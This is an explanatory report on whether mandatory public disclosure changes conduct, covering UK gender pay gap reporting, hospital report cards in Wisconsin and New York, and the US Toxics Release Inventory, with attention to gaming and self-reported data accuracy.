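The researchers found little sign that companies responded to their position among their peers. If companies had, the widest gaps should have shrunk most, as Deloitte suggested they did in Australia, but the spread of published gaps hardly changed between 2018 and 2023.

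### Why another study found only 0.41 points

Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared employers' first and second published filings, instead of using the pay survey, and found a much smaller effect. They summarise the results in *The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The gap narrowed by 0.41 percentage points at employers with 250 to 499 staff and did not narrow at larger ones. Published gaps average 12% to 14%, so 0.41 points is about 3% of a typical gap, compared with 19% in the other study.

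Only employers with fewer women than average improved their pay gap figures, apparently by hiring more women into well-paid jobs. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suspect that these employers needed little more than token gestures to do so.

Timing probably explains much of the difference between the studies. The first filings used pay on 5 April 2017 and the second used pay on 5 April 2018, one day after the first filing deadline. Most employers file in the last month, so the 0.41-point figure mainly reflects what employers did before they had seen their competitors' figures or any newspaper's list of the employers with the largest gaps. The pay survey runs to 2021 and shows the clearest narrowing in 2019.

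Raghunandan and Rajgopal worried instead that employers had acted before the first filing, which would make the rule look weaker than it was. They found that firms whose pay per employee grew faster between 2015 and 2017 reported smaller gaps in 2018. But the pay survey shows no narrowing before 2018 at firms near the threshold, so any early effect there can't have been large.

The studies also cover different people. A published gap is calculated from everyone on the payroll on one day, so a firm that gives smaller rises to the men it already employs can still report the same gap if it hires two highly paid male directors. The survey estimate that includes joiners and leavers is imprecise enough to be consistent with 0.41 points.

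Later filings also suggest that the overall effect was small. The average employer's gap in average pay was 14% in 2017–18 and 13% in 2022–23, and its median gap was 12% in both years. A 19% fall at every employer would have reduced the 14% to about 11%. Gaps might have widened without the rule. Still, the 19% is best read as the effect on people who kept their jobs at firms just above the threshold, so it gives little guidance about much larger employers, such as a bank with 50,000 staff.

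### Denmark and Austria, where the figures stayed inside the firm

Two other countries required similar figures without making them public, so they can help show how much publication matters. Researchers in both countries used the same kind of threshold comparison.

| | Britain | Denmark | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers that must report | 250 or more staff | 35 or more | 150 or more |
| Who sees the figures | Anyone | Employees | Employees, who may not pass them on |
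| Firms compared | 200–249 with 250–300 | 20–34 with 35–50 | 75–149 with 150–225 |
| Change in the gap | 3 points narrower | About 2 points narrower | None detected |
| Source of the change | Slower pay growth for men | Slower pay growth for men | – |

Denmark's law passed in June 2006 and came into force in January 2007. Employers had to compile pay statistics by gender and occupation and give them to employees through their representatives, or write an internal report on equal pay. Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2019), in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, used government records of pay from 2003 to 2008. Men's pay grew 1.7 percentage points more slowly at covered firms, and women's pay did not change significantly. The gap narrowed by about 2 percentage points, or 13% of its earlier level. Covered firms also hired more women and promoted women more often.

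Denmark already required firms with more than 35 staff to have a works council, a body in which managers and workers discuss workplace issues. To separate the law's effect from that of the councils, the researchers measured any jump in pay at 35 staff before the law and subtracted it from the jump afterwards. Men's pay still grew 1.1 points more slowly in firms above that size.

Austria phased in its pay reporting law between 2011 and 2014, starting with the largest employers. Every two years, an employer must report average or median pay for men and women in each occupation group. The report goes to the works council or, if there is none, must be displayed in a common room. Employees may discuss it with colleagues and union representatives but may not reveal it outside the company.

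Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha (2023), in *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap? Evidence from Austria*, used social security records for 1.2 million workers and found no effect on men's pay, women's pay or the gap. The study was large enough to rule out a narrowing of more than 0.4 percentage points. It had no data on hours worked, and it left out the roughly 6% of workers who earned more than the social security ceiling, so it could have missed slower pay growth at the top. That omission probably doesn't explain the lack of effect, because in Denmark the gap narrowed most among low and middle earners.

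### Whether publication is the active ingredient

Gulyas and colleagues argue that publication may matter. In Austria, men tend to work at better-paying companies than women, which accounts for about 10 points of the national gap. A secret report can't help a woman choose a better-paying employer, and newspapers can't write about it. Blundell and colleagues also think publicity may have strengthened the British rule's effect, and point out that Canadian universities, where the public can see staff salaries, narrowed their gaps too.

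Denmark is a problem for this argument because its pay gap narrowed by nearly as much as Britain's, even though its figures were not public. Given the uncertainty in the British estimate, the two effects could easily be the same size. Gulyas and colleagues acknowledge that the Austrian law was, if anything, stricter than the Danish one, and cannot explain why only the Danish law worked.

The Danish result makes more sense if the pressure comes from inside the company. Bennedsen and colleagues cite a bargaining model in which an employer becomes more reluctant to give anyone a large rise because it expects colleagues to hear of it and ask for the same. This mechanism doesn't depend on press coverage, and it predicts slower pay growth for the best-paid staff rather than higher pay for everyone else. Managers may also have expected stricter laws to follow.

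Blundell and colleagues see a further hint in the government's suspension of the rule in March 2020, during the pandemic, because the estimated effect was slightly smaller that April than a year earlier. But this is very weak evidence, since employers had only a few weeks to respond before the April survey date and the survey lost a quarter of its sample that year.

Publication may well have helped in Britain, but comparing the three countries doesn't establish that it did. Their laws covered firms of different sizes, applied in different years and required different reports. A better test would compare employers that publish with similar employers in the same country that report only to their staff.

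### Objections

Campaigners and economists often complain that the British figure, like the Australian one, doesn't measure equal pay for equal work. An LSE blog article calls the statistics "remarkably crude" because they ignore what job people do and whether they work full-time. A company's gap can also fall when nobody's pay changes. Suppose a company employs 200 men and 200 women at £20 an hour, and 100 female cleaners at £12. Women average £17.33, so the average gap is 13%. If the company hands the cleaning to a contractor, its gap falls to zero and the cleaners still earn £12.

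The Scottish campaign group Close the Gap argues in its *Response to the UK Government consultation on equal pay and pay discrimination* (2026) that gap reporting has made pay discrimination less visible. That is plausible, because a company with a 2% gap can point to that figure while paying a woman less than a man who does the same job.

A crude figure has advantages. It comes straight from payroll, leaves employers little room to choose flattering job categories, and shows that men hold most senior posts, which a comparison within each job would miss. Austria's reports, which broke pay down by occupation, came closer to measuring equal pay but had no detectable effect on it.

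A second complaint is that the gap narrowed because men got less, with no gain for women. At the average pay and hours of the men in the study, 2.9% comes to about £875 a year in 2015 prices. Blundell and colleagues accept that transparency rules may not be suited to improving women's pay. The study could have missed a benefit to women if the smaller firms had also raised women's pay to compete for the same workers, but the researchers found no sign of this. The rule partly succeeded if lawmakers wanted to equalise pay at little cost to employers, but there is no evidence that it raised women's pay.

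Employers may not have gained much from lower pay. In Denmark, average pay per employee fell but profits did not rise, possibly because staff became less productive.

There is little evidence that employers stayed below the threshold to avoid reporting. The number of British firms with just under 250 staff did not jump after the government announced the requirement, and researchers found no bunching below the reporting thresholds in Denmark or Austria. Reporting costs an employer little compared with limiting its size.

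Some early filings contained impossible bonus gaps of more than 100% of men's pay because employers entered the gap in pounds instead of as a percentage. In the first year, the average of the median bonus gaps was −22%, with a standard deviation of 1,400 percentage points. Without the top and bottom 1% of entries, the average was 13%. The errors don't affect the 19% estimate, which comes from the pay survey, but they make the bonus figures unreliable for comparing companies. The standard deviation was still 167 points in 2022–23. The reporting website would have caught the most obvious mistakes if it had rejected any gap above 100%.

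### Action plans and the European directive

In April 2025 the median woman in Britain still earned 12.8% less than the median man, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell (2026). Newer rules in Britain and the European Union require employers to do more than publish a figure. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 2025 will require employers that report their pay gap to publish an action plan as well. Plans have been voluntary since April 2026, and the government intends to make them compulsory from spring 2027, once it has passed detailed regulations. Employers will probably have to publish their first compulsory plans by 4 April 2028.

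A plan must contain at least two actions from an official list of 18, one to reduce the pay gap and one to support staff going through the menopause. Mondaq's *Equality Action Plans* describes the current voluntary version, in which an employer writes 200 words about the whole plan and 100 about each action. A director or someone of similar rank approves the plan. The employer would review progress after one and two years, and in more detail after three. Employers don't have to reduce their pay gap, so, as with Australia's policy requirements, they could meet the duty with good paperwork. Lawyers expect the government to enforce the duty mainly by naming employers that don't comply.

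Further regulations will make employers name the contractors that supply their outsourced workers, according to the manufacturers' organisation Make UK. Readers could then at least see that the company in the cleaning example had outsourced the work. The government also plans to require large employers to report pay gaps by ethnicity and disability. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said employers would have to put salaries in job adverts, according to Law360's *Burnham OKs Making Employers Put Pay In Job Ads*.

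The European Union's pay transparency directive, adopted in 2023, comes closer to measuring equal pay. Employers with at least 100 staff must report the pay gap within each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. According to Mondaq's *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, employers with 250 or more staff report every year from 2027, those with 150 to 249 every three years from 2027, and those with 100 to 149 from 2031.

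The directive also requires an employer to review its pay jointly with employee representatives if the gap in any category is 5% or more and the employer can neither justify it on objective grounds nor correct it within six months. Workers can claim compensation, and once a worker has made a plausible case of discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. Employers will presumably dispute which jobs are of equal value, since that decides which gaps appear.

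Most governments have not yet put the directive into national law. The deadline was 7 June 2026, and in September Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* reported that only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had fully done so. Sweden wants to renegotiate the directive. In June Denmark was aiming for 2027 and Austria had not published a draft law, according to Mondaq's *Did Member States Meet The Deadline?*

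Austria could provide some of the missing evidence on the effect of publication, because its employers would move from secret reports to published pay gap statistics. But the directive would give Austrian workers new legal rights at the same time, so researchers would struggle to separate the two effects.

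## Hospitals: public report cards against private feedback

In 2001, some hospitals in Wisconsin had their results published, some received theirs privately and some received nothing. Comparing the three groups comes close to the test that the pay gap studies lack. Hospital research also provides the most careful evidence of gaming, which means improving a reported figure without improving the conduct behind it. Deaths go on record whether or not a hospital wants them to, so researchers can check the published figures against what happened to patients.

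### The Wisconsin comparison

The Alliance, a cooperative through which employers around Madison buy health care, published ratings of 24 local hospitals. It used state records of hospital stays, so the hospitals had no forms to fill in. It rated each hospital better than expected, as expected or worse than expected for deaths and complications in five areas, including heart care and maternity care. The report listed the hospitals from best to worst. The Alliance inserted it in the Madison newspaper, and member employers posted it to their employees' homes.

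In Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler's *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003), the state's other 98 general hospitals were randomly assigned to receive either a private report on their own results or no report. The researchers dropped seven hospitals with inadequate data, which left 115 by their count, although the group sizes in their table add up to 111. After nine months, they asked managers at every hospital what the hospital was doing to improve. In *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), they checked the hospitals' results after two years.

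| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 24 | 41 | 46 |
| Improvement activities in maternity care, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in heart care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in maternity care working to reduce haemorrhage after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in maternity care still rated worse than expected two years later | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

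Haemorrhage after birth was a major cause of the low maternity scores. The low scorers with a private report knew as much about their own results as those in the newspaper, but far fewer of them acted. Some low scorers will improve by luck, a problem that weakened Deloitte's finding about Australia's widest pay gaps. The comparison accounts for this by including hospitals without a report. A little over a third of the low scorers in that group moved up, compared with seven of the eight in the public report.

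But these eight hospitals are a small group and were not chosen at random. They were all in the area where the Alliance buys care, and its earlier efforts may have made them more ready to respond. Only the comparison between private reports and no reports was randomised, and the low scorers' ratings improved about equally in those two groups.

A second analysis, which adjusted for hospital size, gave a different ranking. Hospitals with private reports improved significantly more than those with none, and just as much as those in the public report. Most of this change came from one large regional hospital in the public group, whose rating got worse. When Hibbard and colleagues left it out, the public group again improved most, followed by the private group. But that hospital declined after bad publicity, which is relevant evidence about the effects of publicity, so there is little reason to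 prefer the analysis without it. The study gives fairly good evidence that publication made managers start more improvement work, and weaker evidence that it produced better results than private feedback.

Wisconsin also tested a weak form of private peer benchmarking. The private report contained less information about other hospitals' performance than the public group received, and managers did not have to show it to their boards, whereas Australian employers must now show theirs. Private ratings of American nuclear plants, by contrast, come with pressure from the heads of other operators.

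Publication made managers more critical of the data. On a scale from 1 to 5, managers in the public group rated the data's validity at 2.1 on average, compared with 2.6 among those who received private reports. Within the public group, managers of the lowest-scoring hospitals were the most dismissive. Some managers also expected to raise their score without improving care. Of those asked how it would rise, 15% mentioned only changes in how staff coded patients' records.

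Almost none of the pressure came from patients changing hospitals. Insurance claims from the year before and the year after publication showed no shift towards the better-rated hospitals. Two years later, only 10% of people who had come across the report said they had used it to choose or recommend a hospital. Most local doctors worked with a single hospital, so switching hospitals would usually have meant switching doctors too. The managers had predicted that the report would affect their hospital's image but not its share of patients, and the low-scoring hospitals still acted.

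### How New York adjusts its death rates

The best-known hospital scorecards cover heart bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery. New York has published death rates for each hospital since December 1990 and for each surgeon since 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992.

A plain death rate would make the hospitals that accept the sickest patients look worst. The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) explains how the state corrects for this. Hospitals report about 40 facts on each patient, such as age and whether they have kidney failure. Analysts use thousands of earlier operations to estimate how much each fact raises the chance of death, then calculate a predicted risk for every new patient.

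Suppose a hospital operates on 100 patients. Eighty have a predicted risk of death of 1% and 20 have a risk of 6%, so the expected number of deaths is 0.8 plus 1.2, or 2. If three patients die, that is 1.5 times the expected number. The state multiplies this ratio by the statewide death rate, which was 1.56% in 2015, to get a risk-adjusted rate of 2.34%.

The correction can reverse a ranking. In 2015, Maimonides Medical Center lost 8 of 255 bypass patients (3.14%) and Arnot Ogden Medical Center lost 1 of 80 (1.25%). But the expected death rate was 2.28% at Maimonides and 0.82% at Arnot Ogden, so the adjusted rate was 2.14% at Maimonides and 2.37% at Arnot Ogden.

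Neither figure is much of a guide to quality. One more death at Arnot Ogden would have doubled its rate, and the state's margin of error for that rate runs from 0.03% to 13.16%. Of the 38 hospitals that did bypass surgery that year, only University Hospital in Brooklyn, where 6 of 36 patients died, had a death rate that chance could not easily explain.

The state compares the hospitals' reports with other health databases, checks samples of medical records, and takes deaths after discharge from official death records. Hospitals with serious coding errors have to correct them and undergo further monitoring.

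### Turning away the sickest patients

These checks can't catch a hospital that reports every operation accurately but chooses its patients to improve its score. Suppose the hospital with 100 patients is exactly average and usually has the expected two deaths. Its surgeons can see that ten of the 20 high-risk patients are frail, which the 40 facts leave out. The frail patients have a 10% chance of dying and the other ten have a 2% chance, but the predicted risk is 6% for each of the 20.

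If the surgeons decline the ten frail patients, the figures no longer include those patients' outcomes. The expected number of deaths falls from 2 to 1.4, while the actual number falls, on average, from 2 to 1. The adjusted rate therefore drops from 1.56% to 1.11%, although the surgeons operate no better.

A study of bypass patients alone therefore can't show whether report cards helped. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) instead studied almost 1.8 million elderly Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons can refuse to operate on a patient, but they have no influence over who has a heart attack. The paper used difference-in-differences to compare New York and Pennsylvania with other states.

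Hospital spending on patients in the previous year served as the measure of how ill they were. Among bypass patients in the two report card states, this spending fell by 4% to 5% relative to other states, so surgeons were operating on healthier people. It did not fall among heart attack patients as a whole. Heart attack patients also became slightly more likely to have a bypass, and the whole increase was among those who had not been in hospital the year before.

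The extra operations did little for healthier patients. Among patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with a usual rate of around 9%, and repeat heart attacks also became more common. Deaths in this group rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but the other showed no clear increase. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

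When the same analysis was restricted to patients who had bypass surgery, deaths within a year fell by about 1 point. Earlier favourable studies of New York had found similar falls, including one from 1998 that credited the report cards with a 0.7-point fall in deaths within 30 days. The favourable results may therefore come from counting only the patients whom surgeons agreed to treat.

Surgeons reported the same behaviour themselves. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

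The study covers only two states with report cards, so another change in New York or Pennsylvania at the same time could explain part of its result. The heart failure result held when the researchers compared the two states only with their neighbours, and when they allowed for earlier trends. The data stop in 1994, which was too early for weak surgeons to give up the operation or for hospitals to finish improving. One benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them.

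New York has since changed its rules to discourage surgeons from avoiding high-risk patients. Beginning with patients discharged in 2006, it has left out those in cardiogenic shock, a condition with dangerously low blood pressure, so that surgeons can operate on them without risking their published record. This exclusion removed 610 of roughly 60,800 heart operations in three years. The state also lists "refined patient criteria" among the improvements hospitals have made in response to their results. That phrase could describe better medical judgement or the avoidance that Dranove and colleagues found.

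### Gaming in other hospital schemes

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 45 studies published up to April 2020. One found that racial and ethnic differences in who received bypass surgery widened in New York compared with states without report cards. Another examined bowel cancer surgery in England before and after individual surgeons' death rates became public. Deaths within 90 days fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, while patients' predicted risk stayed at 2.7%, so the surgeons do not seem to have moved to easier cases. But predicted risk reflects only recorded patient traits, so it could miss such a shift.

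Hospitals can also improve a figure by changing when or where something happens. After Cleveland began publishing report cards, deaths in hospital among heart attack patients fell by 4.1 percentage points, but deaths after discharge rose by 3.0 points, and the change in deaths within 30 days was too small to distinguish from zero. Cleveland's hospitals may simply have been sending patients home earlier, as hospitals in many places were at the time. Whatever the reason, anyone who looked only at deaths in hospital would have seen a large improvement. New York avoids this problem by counting every death within 30 days of surgery.

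English hospitals had to meet waiting time targets, with public star ratings and sanctions for those that failed. A study that used Wales, which had no such regime, as a comparison found that the number of patients waiting between 9 and 12 months fell by 67%. It also found some evidence that hospitals moved patients around to meet the targets.

### Whether patients use the scores

In 2018, Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, reviewed the effects of publishing performance data. Its reviewers found only 12 studies that met their criteria. They concluded that publication may make little or no difference to the choices of patients or the decisions of doctors and hospitals, but may slightly improve patients' health. They rated all of this evidence as low certainty and called it inadequate to guide policy.

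Prang and colleagues are more positive, reporting moderate evidence that publication influences which hospitals and doctors people choose. But their method counts how many studies found a significant benefit and ignores how large it was. They also define "moderate" evidence as a significant benefit in more than half of the studies, and only half of the studies on this question found one.

The individual trials are less encouraging about patients. In an American trial published in 2019, researchers gave some pregnant women information about which hospitals had low rates of caesarean births. Among the women who received it, 6.8% chose such a hospital, compared with 7.0% among the rest. Professional buyers seem to take more notice. In New York, insurers that contract with selected surgeons were less likely to sign surgeons with high adjusted death rates.

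The evidence that publication makes hospitals do better is stronger, though uneven. About half of the hospital studies in Prang and colleagues' review found some improvement in how hospitals delivered care. In a randomised trial of report cards in Ontario, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack were 2.5 percentage points lower with publication, but the margin of error ran from 0.1 to 4.9 points. The trial detected no change in the care meant to prevent those deaths, so it is less clear that the report cards caused the difference.

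National results in the United States are weaker. The government's Hospital Compare website at first published only measures of care, such as whether heart attack patients received aspirin, and later added death rates. The 30-day death rate fell by 0.23 percentage points a quarter before this change and by 0.09 points a quarter afterwards. The slowdown may have had other causes, but publishing death rates did not produce a visible improvement.

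### What companies share with hospitals

The Wisconsin hospitals acted on a public rating without losing patients. Concern for reputation may therefore be enough to get managers' attention at companies whose customers will never read a disclosure report. The effect probably depended on how easy the report was to read. Hibbard and colleagues think the report worked because it was widely distributed, made the best and worst hospitals obvious at a glance, and led hospitals to expect another. The Alliance had not published a second report by the two-year follow-up.

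Companies can also choose easier cases. A builder that must publish its accident rate can hand dangerous jobs to a subcontractor, and a bank that must publish complaints can close the accounts of difficult customers. An AI developer that reports safety test results can pick tests its model is likely to pass. For hospitals, Dranove and colleagues suggested reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had an operation. For the builder, that would mean counting every injury on its sites, whoever employed the worker. This remedy is harder to apply to the AI developer, because no register lists the tests it decided not to run.

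Risk adjustment will rarely transfer to corporate conduct. New York could estimate each patient's risk because it had thousands of similar operations a year and an official record of who died. Even so, with 8,356 bypass operations and 130 deaths in 2015, it could tell only one hospital apart from the rest. A regulator with ten companies, a handful of serious incidents and no outside record of them could not calculate an expected rate.

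## The US Toxics Release Inventory: when companies estimate their own figures

The Toxics Release Inventory is the American register of the chemicals that factories, mines and power stations release into the air, water and ground. Most of these sites estimate their releases rather than measure them, and the government publishes the estimates under each site's name. New York State can check a hospital's reported deaths against official death records, but no comparable records exist for most of the Inventory's figures.

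Congress created the inventory in 1986, partly in response to two accidents. In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, killing an estimated 2,000 people and injuring 100,000. Soon afterwards a pesticide leak in West Virginia put 150 people in hospital.

### Who reports, and on what

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the scheme, and the duty to report falls on each site rather than on the company that owns it. According to EPA, a site must report if it belongs to a listed industry, has at least ten full-time employees or the equivalent in hours, and handles more than a set quantity of a listed chemical during the year. That quantity is usually 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) for a chemical the site makes or processes, and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in another way, such as a solvent for cleaning metal parts.

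Sites apply the quantity test to each chemical separately, based on how much they use rather than how much escapes. A plant that uses 9,000 pounds of a solvent does not have to report it even if all of it evaporates, while a plant that uses 30,000 pounds has to file even if it captures every pound.

The list of chemicals began at about 300 and had grown to 744 by 2023 (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, *Validity and Self-Reported Data*). The reporting threshold is only 100 pounds for some of the most harmful chemicals, such as lead. The scheme originally covered only manufacturers, but EPA later added mines, power stations that burn coal or oil, and several other industries.

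Each site files by 1 July for the previous calendar year, according to EPA. For every chemical above the threshold, it reports how much it released to air, water and land, injected underground, or shipped elsewhere for disposal or recycling. More than 21,000 sites report. EPA ranks states and industries by their totals, and campaign groups use the data to publish lists of the worst polluters.

### How a factory estimates a leak

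Emissions from a chimney are fairly easy to measure, because an engineer can put an instrument inside it for a few hours, but leaks are much harder. Song (2025), a reporter at the news organisation ProPublica, describes the Clairton Coke Works near Pittsburgh, which has miles of pipes and up to thousands of valves and fittings that could each leak gas. EPA allows sites like this to estimate their releases using emission factors, which are standard figures for how much a type of equipment or process usually releases.

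A plant that estimates its emissions by multiplying 4,000 valves by an emission factor of 2 pounds per valve per year would report 8,000 pounds. If 50 of the valves are badly worn and leak 500 pounds each, the true figure is nearly 33,000 pounds. Repairing those 50 valves would remove about three-quarters of the pollution but leave the reported figure at 8,000. Closing a production line with 400 sound valves would cut the reported figure by 10% but actual emissions by only about 2%. A plant that estimates this way gets no credit for good maintenance, which is probably what its neighbours most want.

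Emission factors are often inaccurate. According to Song, EPA considers many of the factors for coke ovens "poor" or "below average" in accuracy. In 2006 EPA's inspector general concluded that emission factors had significantly underestimated pollution in several industries.

### Share prices and the long fall in reported releases

EPA published the first figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) studied how journalists and investors reacted, and found that the share prices of reporting companies dropped relative to the market. Studies of this type compare the change in a company's share price on the day of the news with the change predicted from the market's movement. If a company's shares usually move in line with the market, and they fall 0.5% on a day when the market rises 1%, the unexplained change is −1.5%. Averaging these changes over many companies should mostly cancel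 out the effects of unrelated news.

*Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the inventory was published went on to reduce their emissions more than others in their industries. This is the best-known evidence that the inventory works. It suggests that disclosure can influence companies through investors, who can react within hours. The hospital studies lacked this route.

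Konar and Cohen's study uses the emissions that companies reported. A company that wanted to reassure its shareholders could fit better seals or switch to an estimation method that gave lower figures, and the study's result would look the same. Companies with unusually high first reports might also have reported lower emissions later anyway, just as Australia's widest pay gaps may have narrowed anyway.

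Reported national releases fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1995, and by more than half by 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Discharges of Toxic Chemicals Decline* (2003). EPA's *TRI National Analysis 2018* (2020) reports a fall of 9% from 2007 to 2018, or 34% without metal mining, which moves very large amounts of rock containing listed metals. Power stations contributed most to this later fall by emitting less hydrochloric acid and similar pollutants.

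The Clean Air Act limits many of the same emissions, so disclosure was not the only pressure on these companies. Kraft, Abel and Stephan (in Alpha-Gamma Technologies' *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions*, 2004) cite a survey from the early 1990s in which the two most common reasons sites gave for cutting their releases were complying with regulations and protecting employees' health. In another survey they cite, over half of corporate leaders said that pressure from community activists had affected their company's behaviour. Publication probably caused some of the fall in releases, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

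### Comparing the reports with the air

A fall in reported releases matters only if the air got cleaner. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from EPA's own pollution monitors. They studied 12 chemicals and matched each of more than 5,000 monitors with the sites within 50 km. Reported air emissions fell by 48% during the 1990s, but the monitors did not always show similar reductions. The discrepancies were most serious for lead and nitric acid.

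A mismatch like this doesn't prove that a particular report was false. A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic, small workshops below the reporting threshold and sources upwind, so a factory could halve its emissions without much effect on a monitor 40 km away.

De Marchi and Hamilton therefore added a test that needs only the reported numbers. In many large collections of figures, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. For example, a quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate spends longer beginning with 1 than with 9, because it has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000 pounds but grow by only 11% to get from 9,000 to 10,000.

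People who make up numbers rarely reproduce the pattern of first digits described by Benford's law. Among 900 honestly reported figures, about 271 should begin with 1 and 41 with 9. If companies had picked the first digits at random, there would be about 100 of each.

The law doesn't hold for every set of numbers, so de Marchi and Hamilton used the monitor readings as a guide. Where the first digits of those readings became steadily rarer from 1 to 9, they expected the reports to follow a similar pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, so the researchers concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

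Any regulator with a few thousand reports could afford to run this digit test every year. But it checks many reports together, so it can't identify a plant that invented its figure. Innocent habits such as rounding can also distort the digits.

The more serious weakness is that the test does not detect consistent underestimation. If every plant reported exactly half its true release, numbers that began with 1 would begin with a digit from 5 to 9, and those that began with 2 or 3 would begin with 1. Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers begin with 1, 30.1% with 2 or 3, and 30.1% with a digit from 5 to 9. Halving would therefore not change the distribution of first digits, and the test would not detect an emission factor that is half what it should be.

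Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, later applied the same law to reports on lead. They found that the reports had become more accurate and call this a puzzle. Stricter enforcement is not an obvious explanation. Long and colleagues note that, in the year de Marchi and Hamilton examined, fewer than 2% of EPA's compliance cases concerned the inventory, and many of those were about sites that had filed no report.

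### A false figure that stood for four years

Companies' errors can also overstate emissions. In 2016 a Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 1,954 pounds of chromium compounds into the air, up from 164 the year before. It reported 5,556 pounds in 2017 and about the same amount in each of the next two years. EPA assumed that a fifth of this was hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer, and so recorded over 1,100 pounds of it for 2017. The factory had told Oregon's regulator that it emitted about half a pound of hexavalent chromium in 2016.

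The state was right. ProPublica found that Boeing had started counting all the chromate materials it bought, without subtracting what ended up on the aircraft or in filters. EPA staff had noticed the jump and contacted the factory, which told them the data were accurate, and EPA apparently took no further action. Oregon makes companies submit the calculations behind their figures and has officials check them. These checks are much cheaper than installing monitors and would catch this sort of mistake, but they would not reveal that an emission factor is too low.

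ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 sites that appeared to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% said their reports contained errors. The inventory as a whole may be more accurate, because a list of the highest apparent risks will include sites that accidentally overstated their emissions. But a company that had understated its emissions would have had little reason to tell a reporter.

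The Boeing case fits poorly with the theory that publicity makes companies behave better. For four years, a public database showed a factory upwind of several elementary schools releasing alarming amounts of a carcinogen, but none of the 39 people ProPublica's reporter interviewed, including workers at the plant, had heard about it.

### Reductions that happen only on paper

Some of the fall in reported releases came from plants that stopped reporting. Suppose three plants use the same solvent, and each has a reporting threshold of 10,000 pounds.

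| Plant | Used, year 1 | Released, year 1 | Used, year 2 | Released, year 2 | Reported, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 5,000 | 36,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| B | 12,000 | 3,000 | 9,600 | 2,400 | No report |
| C | 11,000 | 2,000 | 11,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total released | | 10,000 | | 8,900 | 6,500 |

The three plants' actual releases fall by 11%, but the published total falls by 35% because plant B's report is missing. Plant B still releases 2,400 of the 3,500 pounds that seem to have been cut. Anyone who treats the missing report as zero will also rank B as the cleanest of the three, although it releases more than C.

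Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated the size of this effect in Massachusetts, where a state law makes sites report how much of each chemical they use, as well as how much they release. The form asks a site that stops reporting a chemical to explain why, but answering is optional. According to an earlier version of the paper in the Alpha-Gamma Technologies proceedings, sites stopped reporting a chemical 3,758 times during the 1990s and gave a reason in about a third of those cases. In two-thirds of those answers, the site said it still used the chemical, but in quantities below the threshold. For the sites that didn't answer, Bennear predicted the reason from facts such as how close they had been to the threshold.

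Nobody knows what those plants went on releasing, so she calculated the trend under three assumptions. The table shows the results for 1991 to 1999, for on-site releases alone and for a total that includes waste shipped elsewhere.

| Assumption about plants that fell below the threshold | Fall in releases at the site | Fall including shipped waste |
|---|---|---|
| They released nothing (the published figures) | 71% | 54% |
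| Their releases followed the average trend of plants still reporting | 65% | 36% |
| They released as much as before, indefinitely | 38% | 31% |

The published paper's headline figure, that up to 40% of the reported decline may not be real, comes from the bottom row. It is an upper limit, because a plant that uses less of a chemical will usually release less of it too, as plant B did. Under the middle assumption, the threshold accounts for about a third of the decline in the wider total but only about a tenth of the decline at the sites themselves. When Bennear counted only the plants that had reported being below the threshold, the upper limit fell to between 15% and 17%. Plants that later resumed reporting released slightly more on average than when they had stopped, which is some evidence for a higher estimate, but these are the plants whose use had gone back up.

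Inaccurate figures affected plants' rankings more than trends. Up to 45% of plants may have been ranked in the wrong quarter of the list. Up to two-thirds of those in the cleanest quarter may have been misplaced, compared with about one in four of those in the dirtiest. The inventory is therefore more reliable for identifying the worst polluters than the cleanest plants.

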